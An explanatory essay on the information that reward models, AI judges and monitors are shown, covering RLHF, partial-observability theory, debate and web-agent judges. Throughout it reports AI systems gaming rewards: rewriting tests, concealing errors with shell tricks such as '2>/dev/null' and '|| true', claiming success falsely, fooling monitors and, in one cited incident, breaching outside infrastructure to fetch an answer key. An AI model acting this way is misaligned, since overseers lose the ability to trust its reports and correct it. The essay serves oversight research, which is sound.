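# What information reward models and AI judges should be allowed to see

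## What an evaluator is and what it can be shown

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further on scores. The model produces a response, something rates it, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The model being trained or tested is the policy, and whatever rates its responses is the evaluator. An evaluator can be a person, a second language model or an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that runs code the policy wrote.

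Evaluators rarely see everything that happens during a task. Suppose a user asks an assistant with web tools to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights, under €150 a night, with free cancellation. The assistant searches, reads several pages, weighs the options in text that the user never sees, submits a booking form and reports back. The evaluator might be shown only the request and the closing message, the full log, or the full log plus the hotel's confirmation. This choice affects both how accurate the rating is and what the policy learns from it.

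### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against that reward model.

The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred that answer. The training pair records the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but no score or reason for the choice.

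A reward model turns such pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with a small one that reads a prompt and a response and produces a single score, r. To fit it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance is 73%, and if it leads by three, 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs. This loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so pairs in the wrong order change the model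 more. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, trains a 72-billion-parameter reward model this way and treats the score as a proxy for quality.

Reinforcement learning then raises the score. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy so that the better-scoring responses become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Most implementations subtract a penalty:

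maximise: average r − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the reference's, and τ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

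This kind of exploitation is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Padding is a common case. Raters tend to favour longer answers, the reward model picks up the association, and the policy learns to write at length. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, arises in much the same way. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the known cases by what the policy exploits. The cases range from surface features such as length, through fabricated reasoning behind a correct answer and the biases of a particular judge, to the task's environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. That environment can include systems well outside the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During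 RL*, cite an incident in which agents from an internal OpenAI model breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to retrieve the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking is one suggested explanation.

Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that tested when a reward model's score stops tracking quality. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. At first both models' scores rose, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the score from the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other. This kind of check reveals errors peculiar to one reward model, but not errors that both share because neither received the relevant information.

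Some researchers think no evaluator can avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure easily. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how much hacking a given evaluator lets through, and designers have some control over that.

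In many settings, human raters are no longer the main source of scores, partly because of cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model less than a cent. An AI judge is a general language model instructed to score or compare responses. When its score is used in training, it is usually called a grader. A widely copied judge prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains only instructions, the user's question and two answers. The instructions include ignoring the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Developers may also give a judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the response. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result and return 1 or 0. A monitor is an evaluator that looks for misbehaviour, and developers normally keep its verdict out of the training signal.

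### The evaluator's view

All of these evaluators fit one description. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, start from the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. An ideal evaluator would score the whole of it. A real one scores an observation, which a fixed function extracts from the trajectory. With "view" as the name for that function:

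reward = score(view(trajectory))

Two trajectories with the same view must therefore get the same score, or the same distribution of scores if the judge is random. Suppose the hotel assistant runs twice, booking a refundable room the first time and a non-refundable room the second, and both runs end with the same message saying that cancellation is free. An evaluator that sees only the request and the closing message has to rate the runs equally. A more capable judge or more careful instructions would not help, because the difference is absent from the input. Training against this evaluator does not favor the honest run, and if non-refundable rooms are easier to find under €150, the policy may well learn to book those. Li and colleagues call this condition evaluation-side partial observability, and they restate a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues on how a worse policy can score higher than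 a better one under it.

Wang and colleagues describe a broader version of the same effect. Any evaluator compresses many different behaviours into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score alike. A stronger judge may fix the problem if the original judge was shown the proof and misread it, but if the proof was left out of the judge's view, only changing the view will.

For the hotel assistant, a designer could put any of the following in front of the evaluator.

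| Information | In the hotel episode | What the evaluator could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Two nights in Lisbon, under €150, free cancellation | Whether the reply addresses the task |
| Earlier turns | A remark, some messages back, that the user cannot manage stairs | Whether the choice fits what the user had already explained |
| Tool outputs | Search results, room terms, the booking site's response | Whether the closing message is true |
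| The reasoning | The text in which the assistant compared rooms | Whether the assistant noticed the cancellation terms |
| The user's profile | Home country, age, past bookings | Whether the choice suits this person |
| An answer key | Every room that met the conditions that day | Whether the assistant missed a qualifying room |
| The outcome | The stay itself, or a cancellation and its refund | Whether the booking worked |

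The answer key and the eventual outcome are outside the trajectory, and so is the profile if the assistant never had it. A complete account of the evaluator's view therefore has to allow for information from outside the trajectory. It also has to allow for either the policy or the evaluator having information that the other lacks. The policy may have seen terms on the booking page that the evaluator was not shown, and the evaluator may be shown that the hotel flooded a week later, which the policy could not have predicted.

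*ParaAgent* (2026) trains a tool-using agent with an AI judge in a set-up close to this example. The judge sees the user's task, the tool results and the final answer. One of its three verdicts is on faithfulness, meaning whether the tool results support the claims that the answer attributes to them. An agent that answers an information-seeking task without any tool evidence receives −0.5. This judge could detect the false promise of free cancellation, provided the room terms appeared in the tool results.

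### How a view goes wrong

Views fail in three main ways. The evaluator sees too little, it sees text that the policy wrote to describe itself, or it sees facts that should not affect the score.

An evaluator can be given a lot of text and still lack the information it needs. In an experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model had to decide whether agents had hacked their reward. It saw the task description, the agent's own trajectory and the recorded outcome, but no records from the host machine and none showing where the reward came from. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. *BenchShield* concludes that the trajectory alone carries too little signal. But a coin toss would have been right about half the time, so the information the model did have seems to have misled it.

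A model's description of its own work can mislead an evaluator even when the evaluator can also see the evidence. The hotel assistant's line "I have confirmed free cancellation" shows what the assistant wrote, but it is weak evidence of what the hotel agreed to. Wong and colleagues observed a policy learning to use such text. They trained a small model on coding problems with a loophole that let it redefine the function that ran the tests, and they penalized it whenever an AI judge, which could read the code, suspected a hack. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in runs without the judge and 29% in runs with it. The share that printed test cases with reassuring labels rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were associated with more mistakes by the judge, but the correlations were very small (about −0.03), so they explain little of its failure.

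Facts that should not count are harder to anticipate, because a designer may include them without thinking. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses and varied one sentence in the instructions, about how the scores would affect the model being evaluated. In the largest shift, a judge marked 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe when the instructions mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when they said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. A keyword search of that judge's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. Across 72 comparisons, 58 showed more leniency or no change. Gupta and colleagues count the ties as lenient, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

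Neighbouring material can have a similar effect. When a judge rates several items in one pass, its verdict on one depends partly on the others. In *Judged in Company* (2026), lowering the verdicts already in the context by one level changed between 8% and 54% of decisions, depending on the judge and the task. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that showing judges the context from an agent's peers changed their ratings of an identical answer. The ratings moved in opposite directions for different judges, so no single correction would undo the effect.

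Extra context can also help a judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), background that explained the user's request consistently improved safety judgments on a set of novel prompts and made no significant difference on a multilingual set. Completely irrelevant text did not affect most judges. Perhaps judges can ignore irrelevant text fairly well, and the risk comes from facts that seem relevant to the verdict, such as its consequences or the scores other answers received.

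### Training and measuring

The same evaluator, shown the same information, can be used to measure a policy or to train it. If it is only used to measure, a failure it misses makes the reported figure wrong but doesn't change the policy. If its score is used in training, the policy can learn to produce the failures that the evaluator misses.

Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is fit for training. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor indicator of how well it suppressed hacking once its verdict affected the reward. Artificial monitors that erred at random did as well as or better than realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes had no pattern for the policy to learn. Liu and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect a reward model to become less reliable during training.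 Optimisation changes which responses the policy produces, so the reward model ends up scoring responses that were rare or absent in its own training data.

Developers usually keep a monitor's verdict out of the reward because penalising the reasoning that the monitor reads can teach a policy to stop mentioning misbehaviour there while continuing to misbehave.

The two purposes overlap somewhat. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The reward model measures the responses without changing the policy, but a larger N makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's errors, as Liu and colleagues point out. A laboratory that tries many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score puts some of the same selection pressure on the benchmark, though with far fewer candidates than a training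 run produces.

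## When the evaluator cannot see the error messages

An evaluator that sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest, and the policy learns from that guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences for an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The agent runs commands in a terminal, and a human evaluator reads only a log of the output. The agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, and the CUDA step may fail. If the agent appends `2>/dev/null` to the command, the computer discards the error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, just as if the agent had skipped CUDA altogether.

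In this example, a failed installation is worse than no attempt, and a hidden failure can be worse still. But if the evaluator tends to assume that the agent never tried when the log doesn't mention CUDA, it will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and training will teach the agent to discard its error messages.

### True return and apparent return

Lang and colleagues use three quantities. The true return, G(s), is the value of a trajectory s to an evaluator who knew everything about it. The belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory s′ after seeing the observation o. The apparent return, G_obs(s), is the value that s seems to have. It averages the true return over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

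G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | view(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

This evaluator has the right values and does the averaging correctly. Real people are less reliable on both counts, so Lang and colleagues consider the model optimistic.

When the evaluator compares two trajectories, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to their apparent returns:

P(s preferred to t) = σ(β × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)))

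Here β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the trajectory that looks better. A standard reward model is trained as though the evaluator had seen everything. Inverting the sigmoid gives the difference in G_obs between any two trajectories, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs, up to an added constant, instead of G. This assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same view. The policy then maximises J_obs, its average apparent return, but the designers wanted it to maximise J, its average true return. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

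The evaluator can err in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues average these errors over the trajectories that a policy produces and compare the averages with those of the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error is higher than the best policy's and it also looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error is lower than the best policy's and it actually performs worse, because it sacrifices too much performance to prove it did well. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, and the definition doesn't require intent.

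### Why one of these failures must occur

Theorem 4.5, the central result, states that if training selects a policy that is worse than the true optimum, and the optimum doesn't look equally good, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any trajectory at least one of the two errors is zero, so

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging over the trajectories of a policy π gives

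J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Let π be the policy that training selects, and π* the truly best one. Training selects for appearance, so π looks better than π*, while its true value is lower. The difference between apparent and true value is therefore larger for π than for π*. Putting the errors in place of these differences and rearranging gives

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0

If two numbers have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. So π must show at least one of the two failures, raising the overestimation error or lowering the underestimation error.

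The theorem proves less than the paper's title may suggest. It covers only a policy that training has fully optimised, and it does not quantify the loss. Overestimation by itself also does not show that a policy is bad. In one of the paper's examples, the best available action looks better than it is, and training rightly selects it. In another, training selects an action that is better than it looks, because the evaluator cannot tell the best action from a terrible one. A policy may also learn to influence what the evaluator believes about things the policy does not control. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the policy hides a bad starting position and another in which it accepts a loss to reveal a good one.

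### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and simpler than those in the paper. An installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth +5 to the user. A failure visible in the log is worth −3, a hidden failure −4, and doing nothing 0. An agent that installs and leaves any errors visible averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.0. One that hides its errors averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5, so the user is better off with the first agent.

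Suppose the evaluator assigns an empty log a 0.25 probability of hiding a failure and a 0.75 probability of meaning that no attempt was made. An empty log then appears to be worth 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1, which is better than the −3 for a visible failure. Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.0, twice the value of the open policy.

| Policy | True value | How it looks from the log | How it looks with exit codes |
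|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide any errors | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The hiding policy's overestimation error is 1.5, all from the half of cases in which the installation fails. The open policy has none, so the hiding policy shows deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator would choose differently. If q is the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure, hiding appears to be worth 2.5 − 2q, which exceeds 1.0 whenever q is below 0.75. That threshold is the penalty for a visible failure divided by the total penalty for a hidden one. In the paper, a visible failure has a penalty of 5 and hiding it adds a further penalty r, so the threshold is 5/(5 + r), or about 0.83 when r is 1.

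A suspicious evaluator can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation succeeds only 30% of the time. Installing openly is then worth −0.6 and hiding errors −1.3, so the agent should do nothing. But with q at 0.9, doing nothing looks worth −3.6 because the evaluator suspects a concealed failure. Installing openly looks best at −0.6, so the agent learns overjustification, attempting a job that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing. With q at 0.25, the agent learns to hide errors instead. No value of q makes doing nothing look best, since the hiding policy produces an empty log only when it fails, while doing nothing always produces one. Lang and colleagues find the same in their version whenever success is unlikely but possible.

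Showing the evaluator exit codes solves the problem in both versions of the example. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, normally zero for success and another number for failure, and discarding the error text doesn't change it. An evaluator who sees the codes can tell a failed command from no command at all. The evaluator can then judge each policy accurately, so training selects the open installation when the odds are even and no installation when they are poor. This works only if the agent cannot alter the codes. In a Unix shell, appending `|| true` to a command makes it return zero even when it fails, so the evaluator needs the code from the installer itself.

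An evaluator who knows how the agent behaves could also judge correctly from the log alone. Someone who knew that this agent always hides its errors would read every empty log as a failure and value the policy at 0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy's apparent value equals its true value for any evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly from it, but they consider this case unrealistic. Knowing the policy is even harder during training, because the policy keeps changing and the evaluator has to update their beliefs after each change.

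Without such knowledge, even an evaluator free to state any preferences may be unable to steer training to the right policy. In a small example with three actions, the best action usually produces the same observation as a worse one, but occasionally produces the third action's observation instead. If the evaluator prefers the best action's usual observation, training selects the worse action, which produces it every time. If the evaluator prefers the other observation, training selects the third action.

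### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

The learning algorithm could account for the evaluator's ignorance. If the designers knew that the evaluator reads an empty log as "no attempt" three times in four, they could attribute its praise to what it thought had happened rather than to the hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs they had specified. Besides the CUDA task, they used one in which the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to it. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves success but produces a long output that the user dislikes. If the evaluator assumes that no error means success, the agent can skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. Detailed logging looks best to an evaluator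 that doubts this. Installing NumPy with the default logging is the right choice in these tests, but it never looks best to the evaluator, because skipping NumPy looks the same as a successful installation and carries no risk of a visible error.

In each setting, they fitted rewards to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for those rewards. The standard method assumed that the evaluator saw everything, while the alternative used the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs.

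| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard method | With the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Silence means a hidden failure: 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Silence means a hidden failure: 0.9 | Installs openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | Silence means success: 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | Silence means success: 0.1 | Logs in detail | Installs quietly (best) |

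The standard method chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and the belief model corrected three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those corrections, in the CUDA case, to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to identify the right policy there. The problems are also very small, with 28 pairs of trajectories to compare in each task, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that the method would work on a real language model.

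Theorem 5.2 explains when the correction can fail. Suppose that the algorithm knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The comparisons still determine only the average return that the evaluator expects for each observation. The algorithm cannot distinguish the true return G from any other return of the form

G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The set im Γ contains the returns that can be produced by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to the constant.

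The CUDA task has a harmful ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. In the illustrative example, both kinds of success are worth 5. Suppose that the evaluator considers them equally likely on seeing the success message, and that the algorithm has already learned all the other values. The feedback then determines only that the two values average 5, so it is equally consistent with 1 for an open success and 9 for a success with errors suppressed. With those numbers, hiding errors would be worth 2.5 and installing openly −1.0, so an algorithm with a perfect model of the evaluator could still train the agent to hide failures. The NumPy task does not have this problem, because the same states occur in several trajectories, and comparing the clear trajectories determines the values of the states in the unclear one.

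In practice the designers would know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. By Theorem 5.4, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes a proportionately small error in the inferred return. This guarantee weakens as the situation approaches ambiguity, and it doesn't apply to the CUDA task, which is ambiguous from the start.

Specifying the evaluator's beliefs is also difficult, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether the package works and whether the agent concealed an error. The evaluator's rating is a weighted sum of the features they believe to be present, and the algorithm has to infer the weights. It can do so if the evaluator's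 beliefs vary in enough independent ways across the observations. For example, if suspicion of concealment were always proportional to belief in a broken package, no amount of feedback would separate the two weights.

Lang and Forré also prove that the designers don't need the evaluator's exact features. A richer set is enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the evaluator's own features allow, and if the observations are varied enough to determine its weights. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of a large model, though for the installer, recording an exit code seems much easier. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

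Some tasks have no such simple fix. For these, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on the full record, which take more effort, with many partial ones, or letting the evaluator question the policy. Questioning the policy requires a way to get truthful answers. Their model doesn't cover agents that describe their own results, including those that claim to have used tools they never ran.

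### A robot hand and raters in a hurry

The problem is older than language-model agents. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Human evaluators compared short video clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which solved the problem.

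Lang and Forré use the same incident to explain belief modelling. An algorithm that modelled the evaluator's belief that the hand had closed on the object could have rewarded grasping rather than hovering in front of the camera. The white lines made such modelling unnecessary. In a later experiment they cite, an overseer could not see whether a policy had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the policy learned to approach the ghost.

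Human raters of language models may have access to the whole record but too little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and asked people to check the models' answers from before and after training. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to read the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

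| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

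Evaluators approved more of the answers, but correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. On the programming problems, their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people much less often.

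Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found that the models had received less information than readers would have supposed. On the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The policy usually saw only the start of the story. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened stories, they estimated that between 86% and 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers. Because the policy had no way to work out the answer and the evaluator could not check it, the policy could improve only its argument.

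Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the story again, accuracy remained close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain. But the policy and the reward model were both given the story, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward model's access.

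The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text, and that shortening inputs is common in widely used training software. The set-up is therefore a useful test of what happens when the evaluator cannot check the answer, but the original paper presented it as standard practice and did not mention that the passage was missing.

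The programming result has held up better. The software also shortened roughly a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study for either task. The results are still fair evidence that a policy trained on two easy tests learns to write programs that fool hurried raters, but they are much weaker evidence about RLHF with an evaluator who has the relevant text.

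### Letting a second model point out what is missing

In their reply, the researchers cited earlier work on debate as a precedent for hiding the passage. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions and also hid the passage from the judge. But unlike Wen and colleagues' reward model, its judges could see an opponent's attacks on each argument, and a program marked the quotations that matched the passage word for word.

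The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, while a debate ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
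| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate from an earlier study) |

Debate recovered a little over 60% of the accuracy a model judge lost when the story was hidden, and nearly all of the accuracy human judges lost. If the judge can read the text, providing it works better than debate. Debate is more useful when the record is too long or too technical for the evaluator.

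It would be reasonable to have a second model check the installation log. With access to the whole terminal session, the model could quote the command that discarded the error messages, and a program could confirm that the quotation appears in the session record. This would help only if the record was complete.

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 16, to pick the arguments that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the selection, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The consultant result matters for training because an ordinary policy facing an uninformed evaluator is in much the same position as a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly compares consultancy to a person deciding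 whether to accept one model's answer, and notes that many errors in earlier human experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison is imperfect because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, unlike deployed models.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, tested debate on a wider range of tasks with model judges. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate gave a small advantage or none over asking the judge directly. When they did have a hidden article, judges did worse with debate than when they could read the article themselves. But when models chose which side to argue, debate was less likely than consultancy to reinforce wrong answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews these experiments and draws the same distinction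 between tasks with and without an information gap. It also cites a study in which training the debaters on the reading questions improved the judge's accuracy by only about 4%.

Much of the benefit in the reading experiments therefore probably came from the evidence that debaters showed the judge. But debate can also help people when there is no artificial information gap. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and both people with mainstream views and sceptics gained about seven points. When a lone consultant argued against the judge's initial view, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among people with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

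Results for model judges are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with opening statements only on five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Debate improved judging in three pairings and made no clear difference in two. In two of the pairings that improved, the judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. In the third, which used two versions of Claude Opus, the judge accepted 33.3 percentage points more of the correct answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

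*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had privileged access to the right answer. The human judges were not experts in the subjects, and the model judges ranged from small open models to GPT-5.2. The finding is a problem for training, which usually requires so many judgments that only a model is affordable as the judge.

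## What judges of software agents are shown

In the installation example, a single missing error message misled the evaluator. Agents that use websites and desktop programs leave a much longer record, and an AI judge usually decides whether they finished the task. The judge's designers can show it screenshots, page contents, lists of clicks and everything the agent wrote. An agent can fake some of these far more easily than others.

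### Records, actions and self-report

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to silence notifications on an Ubuntu computer. The agent reported that "Do Not Disturb" was on. A second model, acting as verifier, found no conclusive evidence in the agent's screenshots, so it operated the computer itself and found that the agent had failed.

Environment records are what the software produced in response to the agent, such as screenshots, page structure, tool output or saved files. The action log lists the agent's clicks, keystrokes and commands. The self-report is whatever the agent wrote about its work, including its reasoning and final message.

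The agent has the most control over its self-report, where it can write anything, true or false. The action log is harder to falsify if the software running the agent writes it, but it records only attempts, so a click on "Save" appears whether or not the file was saved. Environment records also depend on how the application responded, so an agent normally has to make a booking to produce a screenshot of a booking confirmation.

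But agents can influence environment records too. They choose which pages to open, and the installer in the earlier example kept error messages out of the log. An agent could also type "order confirmed" into a text editor and leave the window open. The safest records are those that the agent cannot write to or that the judge collects after the agent has stopped.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a verifier. The paper calls observations of the task's state "attested" evidence, and records of what the agent intended or claimed "asserted" evidence. Timing also matters, so a screenshot taken just before the agent clicks "Save" is only asserted evidence that the file was saved, while reading the file afterwards gives attested evidence. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it cannot count a requirement as met on that evidence alone.

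### A test of web judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measures how often judges of web agents are right. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and labelled each attempt a success or a failure. They could consult the website and its page structure when the screenshots were not enough. A second expert labelled a subset of the attempts, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

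The researchers compared 12 judges, mainly on precision, which is the share of the attempts a judge passed that had actually succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so if a developer used one to choose training examples, more than three in ten of the chosen attempts would be failures.

One experiment with GPT-4o mini varied what the researchers' own judge saw of the final page. The judge read the agent's actions and reasoning in every version. An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's elements that screen readers use. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passed.

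| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision by 2.4 points. Lù and colleagues think this suggests that more information can distract a judge. They may be right, but the difference is small enough that it could be partly chance, and the experiment used one fairly weak model. GPT-4o had slightly better precision with the tree than with the screenshot (69.8% against 68.1%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with the screenshot.

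Seeing the final page improved the judges' precision by less than four points. One reason is that the final page may not show what happened earlier. Another is that judges tended to believe what the agent wrote. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt.

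One error came from the judge misreading its evidence rather than from trusting the agent. When a user asked an agent to buy cereal, the agent put the right box in the cart and reported only that it had found the product, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. More evidence would probably not have helped.

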